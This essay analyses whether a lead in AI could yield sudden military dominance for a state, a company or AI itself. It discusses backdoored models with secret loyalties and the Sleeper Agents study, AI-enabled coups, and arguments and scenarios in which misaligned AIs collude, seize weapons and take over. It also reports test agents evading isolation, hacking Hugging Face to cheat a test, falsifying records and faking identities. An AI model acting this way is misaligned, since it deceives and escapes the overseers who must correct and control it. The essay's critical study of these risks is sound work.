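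With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a six-month lead is 1.7 doublings, or a factor of about 3. When the leader's model can do 27-hour tasks, the rival's can do tasks of about 8.5 hours. If AI research ran three times as fast, the doubling time would fall to 1.2 months. The same lead would then be five doublings, or a factor of 32, and the rival's model could do tasks of about 50 minutes.

| Lead | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 1.2 months |
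|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 9 months | 5.7 times | 181 times |
| 2 years | 102 times | About 1 million times |

The last column assumes that the rival speeds up later than the leader. Suppose instead that both speed up threefold on the same day, perhaps because the rival's researchers can buy access to the leader's models. The gap stays at 1.7 doublings, and the rival reaches the leader's present level in two months instead of six. The factor of 32 arises only if the rival continues at the old pace for six months, until its own models are good enough to speed up its research. The second premise therefore depends on the leader keeping both its methods and its best models to itself.

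Task length also does not measure military power, so a model that can do tasks 32 times as long does not give an army 32 times the firepower. Even in programming, equal multiples of task length do not represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

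The growth rate is more reliable. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the assumptions about how long people take to complete the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. Systematic errors in those times could still make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

### The leads as they stand

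In the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, Dan Wang puts the leading American laboratories six to nine months ahead of their Chinese counterparts. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, also puts the upper end of the gap at nine months, and lists American export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the answers of a stronger one) among the pressures on Chinese developers. At the current doubling time, a lead of six to nine months means handling tasks roughly 3 to 6 times as long. That lead is well short of the one to three years that Aschenbrenner compares to the Gulf War.

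The gap in computing power is wider. Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times as much as China, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates nine times as much. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, compare the main chip designers and expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's total computing power. That gap is larger partly because it covers only the two companies' output, while Chinese data centres also hold foreign chips.

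In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI used satellite images to estimate the computing power of Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units, worked out how much heat these could remove and hence how much power the computers could use, and then estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales. The campus has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, and Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

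In 2024, Aschenbrenner expected electricity and construction to limit the largest data centres more than chips would, and thought China could therefore "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms". China does have the electricity, and *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how its new power plants could help it narrow the gap. But so far it doesn't have enough good chips to use that power.

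Theft could still erase the lead in software. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company soon trains a superhuman AI researcher, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and maybe the model itself. China could not steal the data centres in the same way. If both countries ran the same model and the United States had nine times as many chips, it could run nine copies for every one in China. Parrack therefore considers computing power a more important advantage than a few months of research. More chips mean more AI researchers and experiments, and later more AI workers for the economy and the armed forces.

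However, the ratio overstates the advantage of any single American project, an objection Parrack also considers. If four American companies shared the country's computing power equally and China pooled all of its own, each company would have only 2.25 times as much as the Chinese project. The United States could use its whole advantage only if its companies cooperated, either by choice or because the government made them.

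There is no good public estimate of the gap between the leading American companies. Wang names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as the leaders without ranking them. Comparing their public models would not establish the gap, because AI companies have stronger models that they have not released. METR's study had unusual access to one company's internal data, but not to its competitors'. If the top companies are only a month apart, the leader's models can handle tasks about 1.2 times as long as its nearest rival's models can, and even research at three times the speed would raise this only to 1.8. With a lead that small, a rival could move ahead with its next model, so a company that wanted to dominate the world's armed forces would first have to stay ahead of the other leading American companies.

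### Decisive advantage without an explosion

A small lead might also grow without an intelligence explosion. In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that a project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if AI improved gradually, but the AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed.

Kokotajlo argued that a leading project can keep its own discoveries secret while using whatever everyone else publishes or sells. He reasoned that one company can keep secrets more easily than a whole economy, where somebody will always leak or sell something. He thought investors or a rich parent company might support such a project for years while it sold nothing.

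Christiano replied that a project which refuses to sell its technology gives up money that its competitors will spend on chips, electricity and other people's inventions. Suppose two projects each start with $10 billion a year. One hoards its technology and stays at $10 billion, while the other sells and doubles its income every year, reaching $80 billion after three years. A project would need a large share of the world's spending to own more computing power than everyone else combined, and by then it would resemble a coalition of states more than a company.

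Kokotajlo accepted that hoarding would fail in the long run but thought a few years might be enough. Both agreed that a major state could pull ahead gradually and eventually win a war easily, and that this would happen sooner if technology advanced faster. Britain defeated China in the First Opium War (1839–1842) after decades of industrial growth that would have looked slow from year to year. But Britain never gained the same superiority over France or Prussia, which bought and copied its machines and hired its engineers. Gradual progress therefore favours a leader mainly over countries that cannot copy its technology, and China has been copying quickly.

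AI companies now do some of what each of them described. They sell access to most of their models, which helps pay for chips, and use stronger unreleased ones in their own research. Selling access also helps rivals catch up through distillation. The hoarding strategy has become more plausible since 2019 because AI now speeds up research directly, so a secret model can be valuable to its owner even if it earns no revenue.

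### From research to weapons

Whoever holds superintelligence would still have to turn a lead in AI into a lead in weapons. Aschenbrenner imagines a billion automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human, making a century of military progress in less than a decade. He expects swarms of autonomous drones, much better missile defences and weapons that nobody can yet imagine.

In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) treats this claim as depending on how many years of progress, at the old human pace, AI could produce in one calendar year if it did all the intellectual work of the people who develop batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. Nobody has measured this, because no such AI exists. Recent results in mathematics or programming provide little evidence, since an engineer who designs a new engine also has to build and run it.

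Aschenbrenner's figures imply at least ten years of progress per year. At that minimum rate, a lead of two to three years would be worth 20 to 30 years of military technology, the same as in the Gulf War. But today's lead of six to nine months would be worth only five to seven and a half years, which would be useful in a war but hardly decisive against another great power. The United States could not control the Soviet Union even during its four-year nuclear monopoly. For a lead of six to nine months to match the Gulf War advantage, military technology would have to advance 27 to 60 years per year. Aschenbrenner does consider it plausible that a lead of months could be decisive if the intelligence explosion is very fast.

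Designs also have to be turned into weapons in large numbers. Aschenbrenner expects robots to build factories that build more robots, until the leader has millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. But the economic growth he considers plausible, in the tens of percent a year, implies a slower process. At 30 percent a year, an economy doubles in about two years and eight months, and a nine-month head start gives the leader about 22 percent more output. Over ten years, an economy growing at 30 percent would become more than eight times as large as one that started at the same size and grew at 5 percent. That gap would require the rival to go without the same technology for the whole decade, although it is only months behind in AI.

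Robots are also much less advanced than software. Erdil expects that by next year AI will be able to control robots doing simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. A factory that builds and repairs itself needs far more than that. The United States would also start behind China in manufacturing, as it does with small drones. If China stole or copied a new weapon's design, it might mass-produce the weapon first.

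The fifth premise is that the leader can design, build and deploy the weapons and disarm its rivals before any of them has a comparable system. If design took three months and production a year, a rival nine months behind would have its own superintelligence half a year before the weapons were ready. The leader would also have to defeat nuclear forces, which Aschenbrenner thinks it could do by finding submarines and mobile launchers, sabotaging weapons with tiny drones, and shooting down any remaining missiles. In the meantime, rivals could try to sabotage the leader's data centres, and a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is based on that threat.

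The argument that a lead of a few months would be enough is strongest for hacking, because software needs no factories and an attacker can prepare in secret. An attacker whose model finds flaws that its rival's model misses could disable radars, supply systems and communications on the first day of a war. But it would have to disable nearly every important system at once, without rehearsing on the real networks, and keep them disabled while the victim's engineers disconnected machines and restored old copies of their software. Even if this worked, the victim would still have soldiers with rifles, and artillery that crews can load and aim by hand, and the attacker would need its own forces to make them surrender.

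## The claim that an AI company, or AI itself, could take control of armed forces

In the other two readings of the claim about superintelligence, a company or the AI itself ends up in control of armed forces. Both rest mainly on the idea that an attacker would not need to defeat an army that already ran on the attacker's software. Either outcome would depend on armed forces having already given AI control of weapons and headquarters for ordinary military reasons.

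### Depending on one company

*Could a company overpower nations* (2026), a post by Ajeya Cotra on the blog Planned Obsolescence, sets out the case that an AI company could take control of armed forces. Cotra expects people to need AI more and more to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. This has already happened in software, where AI finds security flaws so quickly that developers need AI to patch them in time. Auditors may need AI to counter automated fraud, and police may need their own drones if anyone can send a drone to hunt down a person. Eventually every country's armed forces would rely entirely on AI for protection from other countries' AI.

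At that point an army could still change suppliers. Cotra describes ChatGPT and Claude as fairly interchangeable and says Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other over the last couple of years. The claim that a company could take control therefore also depends on Aschenbrenner's premise that a small lead will become a large one. Rival models would then be too weak to defend against the leader's model or to find hidden faults in it. Cotra writes that if Claude were the leader, people might have to rely entirely on Claude for protection against it.

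Cotra sees two dangers in this. The company might sell the government a model trained to serve the company's values or its chief executive instead of the chain of command, so the government would in effect be employing double agents. Or the company might keep its best model for internal use and develop weapons that threaten the US military. The second plan would be harder to carry out because, unlike a company whose software already ran the army, the company would need time, as well as factories and test sites that it could hide from the government.

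The evidence that armed forces are becoming this dependent is mixed. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports Emil Michael's complaint that the Pentagon has used too little AI. But until early 2026 Anthropic was the only company with a large language model on the Pentagon's classified networks, so reliance on one supplier arose without an intelligence explosion. According to a review from Fudan University in Shanghai, the Pentagon has since cleared eight companies for these networks, officially to prevent "AI vendor lock".

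Having eight suppliers is good protection as long as their models are about equally capable. It would help much less if one company were far ahead, because switching to a weaker model could leave the army vulnerable.

Most military equipment does not depend on AI yet, and that may change slowly. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) identifies eight bottlenecks, including cultural inertia, bureaucracy and testing requirements. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a former Army Ranger, told Luisa Rodriguez in an October 2025 interview that competition for speed would eventually push people out of the loop, but that this would take decades. If Scharre is right and an intelligence explosion comes within a few years, the leading AI company would face an army still run largely by people.

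### Why coups need willing people

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers moved slowly and avoided using force. Enough members got into the building to vote against the decree, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after announcing it. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office in April 2025, gave part of the credit to the half-hearted way soldiers and police had carried out their orders.

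Automated forces would not hesitate like this unless someone had trained them to. *Extreme power concentration*, an article by the researcher Rose Hadshar for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that mature democracies almost never have coups, but warns that a small group with a large AI workforce might seize a government without help from other people. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours in an interview that a coup, an invasion or a company the size of Amazon now needs many people who are willing to cooperate, and that this limits what anyone can attempt.

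A plot that needs many people is also hard to keep secret. If a coup needs 100 officers and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent. With ten officers, that chance falls to about 10 percent. AI could do much of the planning, communication and surveillance that the other 90 would have done.

The article describes three ways to gain control of enough military AI for a coup.

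| Route | How it works | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty | Officials have military AI trained to obey one leader instead of the law | A head of state or senior official |
| Secret loyalty | A model appears to behave normally but serves the person who arranged its training | Company leaders, a foreign state or a faction in the government |
| Hacking | An attacker breaks into many military systems at once, then disables or directs them | A company or state with much better AI |

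Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar also stress exclusive access in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). If only a few people could use the best models, they would have better strategists, hackers and weapons designers than anyone trying to stop them. This is close to Cotra's second danger, except that the people with access might be officials.

Experiments show that something like secret loyalty is possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to behave well until a particular cue appeared, and standard safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behaviour. Hadshar worries that a model with a secret loyalty could help to train its successor and pass the loyalty on, until a later version reached the armed forces. The person it served might never have to order a visible attack, because it could be enough for military systems to ignore certain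 orders at a critical moment.

Human soldiers are not a dependable safeguard either. They have carried out hundreds of coups, and 80,000 Hours points to cases where a few battalions took power by persuading the rest not to intervene. The political scientist Naunihal Singh found in his study of coups in Ghana that soldiers mostly try to join the side they expect to win. A small automated force that clearly would not back down could therefore lead other soldiers to side with it, long before robots had replaced most of them.

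Automation could also make coups harder. If every military system refused to act against a parliament, a plotter could not win over some units with promotions or money, as plotters have often done with officers. But this safeguard would depend on the few people who train the systems rather than on thousands of soldiers, and a single hidden change could disable it in every system.

For now, a coup would need people to hold buildings, guard prisoners and stop traffic, because robots are a long way from being able to occupy a capital. *Killer robots are on the horizon* (Duncan, 2026) describes footage that the San Francisco company Foundation released in May of its humanlike Phantom robot gingerly loading a mortar.

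Hadshar takes military coups seriously but also expects companies to gain power through wealth, political deals and control of information. In the article's invented scenario, a company called Apex AI gets three of the nine seats on a government council that decides, among other things, which AI the military buys. Apex also supplies the council's AI advisers, which quietly favour the company. Executives at Apex and another AI company become strong enough to seize the council but never need to, because it already approves what they want. The armed forces would still answer to the government, so there would be no obvious moment to resist.

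### Cotra's two remedies

One protection would be to keep several companies at the same level, but Cotra doubts that anyone could arrange this precisely, and a tighter race would leave each company less time to make its models safe. Cotra is more interested in two legal duties. Companies would have to sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants to buy it. They would also have to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls that make it hard for the chief executive or anyone else to secretly train them otherwise. An outside body would check that companies did both.

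The duty to sell would help against a company that hides its best model, because the government and rival companies could study the model and use it to defend themselves. But a company with enough chips to run a million copies would still be far stronger than a customer who could pay for only a thousand. Criminals and hostile states could also buy the model. Lawmakers could limit access to the government and approved testers, but then a president planning a coup would have the model while most of the public did not.

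A military AI's duty to obey the law protects better against a company than against a head of state, who can claim to be using a constitutional power, as Yoon did. A law-abiding military AI in Seoul that night would have had to judge whether the decree was valid, whether troops could enter the parliament, and whom to obey until a court ruled. Legislators could settle some of these questions beforehand, for example by forbidding any military system to act against the legislature, but they cannot foresee every dispute. Commanders would also worry that a system might misread the law and refuse a lawful order in battle.

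Both duties depend on inspectors who can tell what a model was trained to do. In an exercise that Anthropic described in 2025, four teams tried to discover a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. Three succeeded. The fourth failed, and it was able to use the model but not to examine its inner workings or training data. A government that only buys access to a model is in a similar position, so the inspectors would need to see inside the company. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic show that a company can agree to this kind of access, but a legal duty would also have to cover companies that don't want to.

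### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

A comment under the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who used AI to seize power would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power for itself, because they would have to trust the AI with the coup and could not easily use other people to control it. Laws against secret loyalties would not solve this problem, because nobody would have caused the misalignment on purpose.

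Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that AI systems could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. Systems with roughly human abilities could do it if they outnumbered people, controlled more resources and worked together. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so Karnofsky estimated that whoever trained the first such model could immediately run several hundred million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

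For example, if training takes 10³⁰ operations, and a copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second to work as fast as a person, the computing power that trained the model could run about 300 million copies for a year. If training took only a thousandth as much, the number would be about 300,000, so the estimate depends heavily on how much computing power it takes to train a human-level model. Cottier and Bye's figures imply that Colossus 2, the largest data centre, has the computing power of about 1.2 million Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so on the same assumption Colossus 2 could run about 12 million copies, and fewer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. That would still be a very large workforce, and one that doesn't tire, but it is far below Karnofsky's estimate.

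Karnofsky argues that copies of an AI program, though they cannot occupy a city themselves, could earn money, recruit human allies and operate robots and weapons remotely. He compares them to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilisation over the internet. People could shut down the computers, but Karnofsky thinks that a large enough population of AI systems would probably find some way to secure computers of its own. This last claim is the weakest part of the argument, because large data centres need enormous amounts of power and cooling and, as Horinger shows, satellites can see them. The argument is stronger if the economy and armed forces depend on the same data centres as the AI systems, because switching them off would then do great harm.

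Karnofsky's argument about numbers deliberately leaves out why AI systems would attack. Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* addresses this question, arguing that if today's methods lead directly to powerful enough AI, disaster is likely unless developers take specific countermeasures. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith adds that many classic arguments assume an AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. If success is unlikely and failure means that people retrain or delete the system, even a misaligned AI may do better by cooperating. Armed forces that hand weapons to AI therefore provide the means for a takeover and also improve its chance of success, which makes an attempt more attractive to a system that weighs its odds.

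### Could rival AI systems work together?

Karnofsky thinks a government's own AI would fail to protect it from a rival's if the systems had more in common with each other than with people, because the balance of power that mattered would then be between all AI systems and all humans.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes one way this could happen. In one of its two endings, the leading American and Chinese systems are both misaligned. Each government puts its AI in charge of more and more industry and military planning because it fears falling behind the other. As the arms race becomes more dangerous, the governments turn to their AI systems to negotiate peace. The systems agree on a joint successor. Both governments expect it to enforce the treaty, but it serves the AI systems, which eventually get rid of the humans. Cotra thinks such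 cooperation is possible even between systems that don't share a goal, because developers are likely to train them in broadly similar ways, which could give both an incentive to undermine human control.

The scenario is a story rather than evidence, and it does not address a difficult problem. Each system would have to trust the other not to report the plot to its government in return for a reward. If the systems found a reliable way to prove their intentions to each other, people might be able to use it to check those intentions too. Governments could also offer a system something it values for exposing a plot. These ideas would help only if officials thought of them before relying on AI for almost all their information about the other side.

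There is now some evidence that AI agents cooperate without permission. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, recalls expecting a much smaller incident before the investigation. OpenAI had meant to keep the 1,200 agents apart, but they found a way to communicate, and 700 of them took part in the attack. Most of the attackers were looking for information that would help them cheat on a test. Some gave up their own chance of passing to help the group, and some tried to falsify the records of their actions.

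Other tests have gone wrong in similar ways. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) counts three major incidents. In one, agents created fake human identities during a security evaluation by the British government's AI Security Institute. In another, OpenAI agents used an old German-language wiki to collaborate on tasks. Moody dislikes the word "rogue" because it makes software sound human. Whatever the behavior is called, it would be a problem for armed forces, because a system that breaks rules to get a better test score might also break them to report more destroyed targets.

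Cotra feels that the Hugging Face attack is more than halfway from the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier to a full AI takeover. That estimate seems too high for armed forces. The agents worked entirely in software, and most were trying to cheat on a test, not to gain lasting power. They also all came from OpenAI, so the attack is weak evidence about whether an American and a Chinese system would trust each other. It is much better evidence that keeping agents apart may not stop them from forming a group, though many plans for controlling AI assume it will.

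### Weapons that an AI would not have to seize

Karnofsky's AI systems would have to acquire money, computers and weapons, and people might notice at every step. In their August 2026 LessWrong post *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over*, Khursheed and TurnTrout argue that militaries are already giving AI capabilities that it would otherwise have to seize. Cotra suggests that as companies give more of their work to AI agents, a misaligned group of agents could gain control of a company's operations and of the models it trains next. If governments and armed forces depended on those models by then, the group could use the models to take power by force.

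The Pentagon's plans for drones and AI agents show that armed forces want to delegate more. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) calls the July attack in Zaporizhzhia the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians.

But a distant AI could have done little with those drones, because they apparently had no antennas through which anyone could redirect them in flight. To misuse them, an AI would have had to change their software before launch or mislead the people who planned the attack. *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) objects more broadly that pilots still operate most drones and crews still have to launch them.

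A misaligned general-purpose model would gain far more from the systems that direct many weapons at once, such as software that assigns missions to a swarm or sends updates to thousands of drones. Armies also most want to automate these systems, because no officer can supervise every drone. A misaligned model in a headquarters could deceive officers into attacking the wrong target, but it could not carry out the attack without them as long as the agents in Agent Network do not select or strike targets themselves.

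## The case that AI will not bring such sudden dominance

Sceptics generally accept that AI will make armed forces stronger, but they doubt that a state, a company or an AI could turn a lead in AI into sudden control of everyone else's forces. Some argue from the nature of war, some from how slowly armies and factories change, and some from how quickly weaker states get new technology.

### Enemies who adapt

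Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, considers what a country would gain in war from artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, expects AGI to make better and faster decisions than people, but thinks both advantages are easy to overstate.

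Better decisions help less when the enemy is unpredictable. Suppose a general has to guard two mountain passes but has enough troops for only one. A clever attacker will find any pattern in the general's choices, but if the general tosses a coin, even a perfect intelligence will run into the defenders half the time. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy, and Weisiger thinks commanders learn to behave this way through competition. But randomizing only helps while the forces stay the same. An attacker with enough drones for both passes doesn't need to guess, and an attacker who has hacked the general's phone may know which pass is defended.

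Weisiger's main historical example is the German conquest of France in 1940. German commanders misled the Allies about where the main attack would come, then advanced through the Ardennes. If the Allies had noticed sooner and diverted the troops they were sending into the Low Countries, they could have surrounded the attackers. An AGI might have found the best plan available, but that plan could still have failed.

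Weisiger also expects a new military AGI to have blind spots that enemies can exploit. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a similar possibility, in which AI beats experts by being vastly superhuman in some ways and idiotic in others. Simpler systems already have such blind spots. Steckler's study for the Carnegie Endowment describes how US Marines got past an AI camera by posing as trees and hiding in cardboard boxes.

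Weisiger considers hacking the most likely area for a big advantage, but notes that the most important systems often have no connection to outside networks. Russia has had strong reason to use its best cyber weapons against Ukraine, yet it has not disabled the country. The Stuxnet worm did reach disconnected computers at an Iranian uranium plant and wreck centrifuges, but that attack took years to prepare and targeted one site. To disarm a great power, an attacker would have to get into many such sites at about the same time.

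Faster decisions have limits too. In Ukraine, both sides answered drones with jammers and nets, and any weapon that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's main target. Weisiger expects losses in a war between advanced armies to be so heavy that resupply would limit even a force led by AGI. Suppose an army starts with 10,000 drones, and each day loses 5 percent of them and receives 200 new ones. Its stock will shrink towards 4,000, the point at which losses equal deliveries. If AI halved the loss rate, the stock would settle at 8,000 instead, and the army would still need more factories to get back to 10,000.

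Military victory may also fail to make people obey. The United States had more than enough force in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted. Weisiger thinks AI propaganda would not solve this problem, because people who suspected that a message came from an enemy's AI might resist harder.

Most of Weisiger's evidence comes from wars in which the weaker side had time to respond. Ukraine and Russia have had years to answer each other's drones, whereas Iraq's army collapsed within days in 1991. Weisiger's argument is therefore strong if the leader is only a few months ahead, or if its AI only makes better plans for existing weapons, but weaker in Aschenbrenner's scenario, where the leader fields weapons so advanced that the enemy would need years to find a countermeasure.

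### Taking weapons, building them or persuading soldiers

In an October essay, Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, describes three ways an AI might seize military power. It could take over existing weapons, build its own, or persuade armed forces not to fight back.

Taking over existing weapons would be hard because there are so many of them and most are offline. The US military has more than 2 million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad, in about 80 countries and territories. It has thousands of combat aircraft, thousands of tanks and artillery pieces, hundreds of warships and millions of small arms. People operate this equipment, and most of it is locked up, guarded and not connected to the internet. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and other equipment. He writes that AI agents could have disabled almost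 none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

An AI could command such a force only after the military had replaced much of this equipment, and the military tends to replace equipment slowly. Some cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete. The Pentagon's nuclear command system used eight-inch floppy disks, a technology from the 1970s, until 2019. The Army took 12 years to introduce even a new fitness test.

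This is good evidence that an AI could not soon command the whole American arsenal, but an attacker might not need to. A helicopter that no hacker can reach still depends on networks for fuel, spare parts and orders. An AI that corrupted those networks could keep many helicopters from fighting effectively without controlling any of them. The Pentagon is also automating its headquarters much faster than its tanks, so a count of offline weapons overstates the force's independence from AI.

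An AI that tried to build its own weapons would face the same shortages as American manufacturers. According to the Carnegie study, these manufacturers depend on China for batteries, rare earth minerals and many basic chips. One drone maker told Steckler that building drones in the United States costs 100 times as much because the military restricts Chinese components. Companies that build unmanned ships compete with data centre developers for the same Caterpillar engines. An AI with plenty of money could outbid other customers, but large orders for engines and explosives would be hard to hide.

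Kaveh (2026), a physicist and science fiction writer, makes this objection more generally in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*. Kaveh complains that writers of extinction scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on misaligned AI and only a few vague paragraphs on how it kills everyone. They treat the world like a chess game that the better player is sure to win somehow. Kaveh argues that a machine civilisation would have to move enormous amounts of material around the globe, and that people would probably notice preparations for a worldwide attack.

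How long the build-up takes depends on how fast the machines can multiply. Growing from 10,000 robots to 10 million takes ten doublings. That would take a decade if the number of robots doubled every year, or two and a half years if it doubled every three months. Both rates are guesses, because nobody has built a factory that reproduces itself.

Kaveh's point about detection is strongest against a secret plot. In *AI 2027*, his main example, governments put AI in charge of industry, so it can build openly with their protection. Logistics would still slow the AI down, but a delay does not justify the "probably ever" in Kaveh's title.

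Persuasion would need the least hardware. An AI might threaten, blackmail or deceive leaders into ordering their forces to stand down, or gain control of something so dangerous that nobody dared to resist. Steckler notes that subordinates would have to obey the order, and Weisiger doubts that any message, however well written, could make soldiers act against their core interests. But soldiers would find an order to stay in barracks much easier to obey than an order to storm a parliament, and some would welcome it. An AI might need to deceive them for only a few days. Armed forces can easily reduce this risk by requiring officers to confirm such orders in person or through a separate channel.

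### Why armies adopt AI slowly

In the Carnegie study, Steckler examined eight barriers to the spread of AI in the US military, using autonomous drones as his main example. He drew on his own service and on interviews with American officials, Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers. He also considered which barriers would fall if the United States suddenly found itself in a total war with a power such as China.

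| Barrier | Example | Likely effect of a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best vision models that run on small devices do about 30 percent worse than laboratory versions | More money and talent, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Culture | The Army kept pairing Apache helicopters with unsuitable Shadow drones until 2025 | Resistance at first, then change |
| Bureaucracy | Replicator was meant to supply thousands of drones but had delivered only hundreds by its deadline | Much faster decisions |
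| Politics | Congressional committees repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring its Global Hawk drones | Most resistance disappears |
| Industry | Drone makers rely on Chinese parts | Output rises, but the worst shortages last for years |
| Testing | The Fire Scout unmanned helicopter first flew in 2013, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019 | Shorter tests, with some minimum standard |
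| Integration | A warship captain put off an AI update during fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024 | Still very complex |
| Oversight | Pilots have waited from five minutes to an hour for permission to fire | Some steps speed up, but people still approve attacks |

The Shadow programme shows how several barriers can reinforce each other. The drone took a long time to launch and could not fly in weather that Apaches could handle. Units began leaving it behind on combat deployments, but officers had few ways to report the problem and good reasons to claim success. In 2021 the Army named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to pairing the drone with Apaches. The Army was still publishing papers praising the idea in 2024, months after announcing that it would end the programme.

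Hegseth's board can waive rules but cannot make a captain trust new software during a battle. Scharre (2026) wrote in March that bureaucracy, slow purchasing and military culture hold AI back more than ethical rules do. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, warns that AI will stay confined to a few enthusiastic offices unless the Pentagon also builds up its workforce and infrastructure.

Militaries sometimes adopt weapons quickly. The small company SpektreWorks won a $30 million contract in summer 2025, and its LUCAS attack drone was flying in combat against Iran less than a year later. But LUCAS is a copy of Iran's Shahed drone, so its makers started with a proven design. An entirely new weapon would also need new training, tactics and supply lines.

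### Help for weaker states

The barriers Steckler describes would slow the United States whatever its rivals did. Paul Scharre argues in *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that rivals are also catching up. He says the United States has no clear advantage in drones or AI and will not be able to gain one, because both come from commercial industries that sell around the world.

His main evidence is the first phase of the war with Iran, from 28 February to 8 April. Although American forces dominated the skies, Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. Its attacks killed seven American service members, destroyed a $300 million E-3 radar aircraft, and hit five refuelling planes and several ground radars. The Iranian government survived and kept control of the Strait of Hormuz.

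Defending against these attacks was expensive. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, roughly 114 times as much as a $35,000 Shahed drone. By June the United States had used roughly half of its Patriot missiles. According to Scharre, a newer interceptor called Merops costs about $15,000, which would make it cheaper than a $35,000 Shahed. But some estimates put the cost of a Shahed at only $7,000, so even Merops might cost twice as much as its target.

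In another example, Ukraine sank 13 Russian ships in two years with drone boats and anti-ship missiles, despite having almost no navy. Ukrainian drone technology has also beaten American products in a Pentagon contest. In the first phase of the Drone Dominance programme, a drone guided through an optical fibre, entered by a Ukrainian company and its British partner, scored 99.3 out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the runner-up. In *Why the Pentagon Was So Spooked About the B–1 Bombers in England*, Feldstein (2026) sees the Pentagon's alarm as a sign that the spread of technology has begun a new era of warfare.

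AI models spread quickly as well. Distillation helps Chinese companies keep up with American ones, and in October 2025 the best models that anyone could download were about three months behind the leaders. Scharre argues that military advantage therefore depends on who learns to use a new technology first. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier but fell behind Japan and the United States before the Second World War, partly because it had put the air force in charge of naval aviation. Scharre also cites Stephen Biddle's finding that the technological gap between opponents in land wars from 1956 to 1992 averaged less than three years.

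The Iran war supports Scharre's claim about cheap weapons much better than his claim about AI. Iranian missiles destroyed the E-3 and hit the refuelling planes, and there is little sign that AI made much difference to Iran's attacks. Iran also suffered far more damage than it inflicted. The fighting resumed after Scharre's essay appeared and continued into December without an American victory. A weaker state can evidently inflict heavy losses on a stronger one without matching its military power.

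Scharre's argument also depends on AI companies continuing to sell access to their best models. If a company kept a model to itself, rivals would have no answers to copy, though they could still steal the model. Scharre wants to extend an American lead from three months to 18 by restricting access and cracking down on copying. He considers this a modest head start that would give the armed forces time to adapt. But if capability, by METR's measure, keeps doubling every 3.6 months, an 18-month lead is five doublings, or a factor of 32. Aschenbrenner would expect a lead that long to bring a major military advantage.

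If two countries had equally good models, the one with more chips would still have an advantage. Scharre compares computing power to factories in the industrial age and wants tighter limits on chip sales to China, which would make little sense if a country's lead depended only on the quality of its models.

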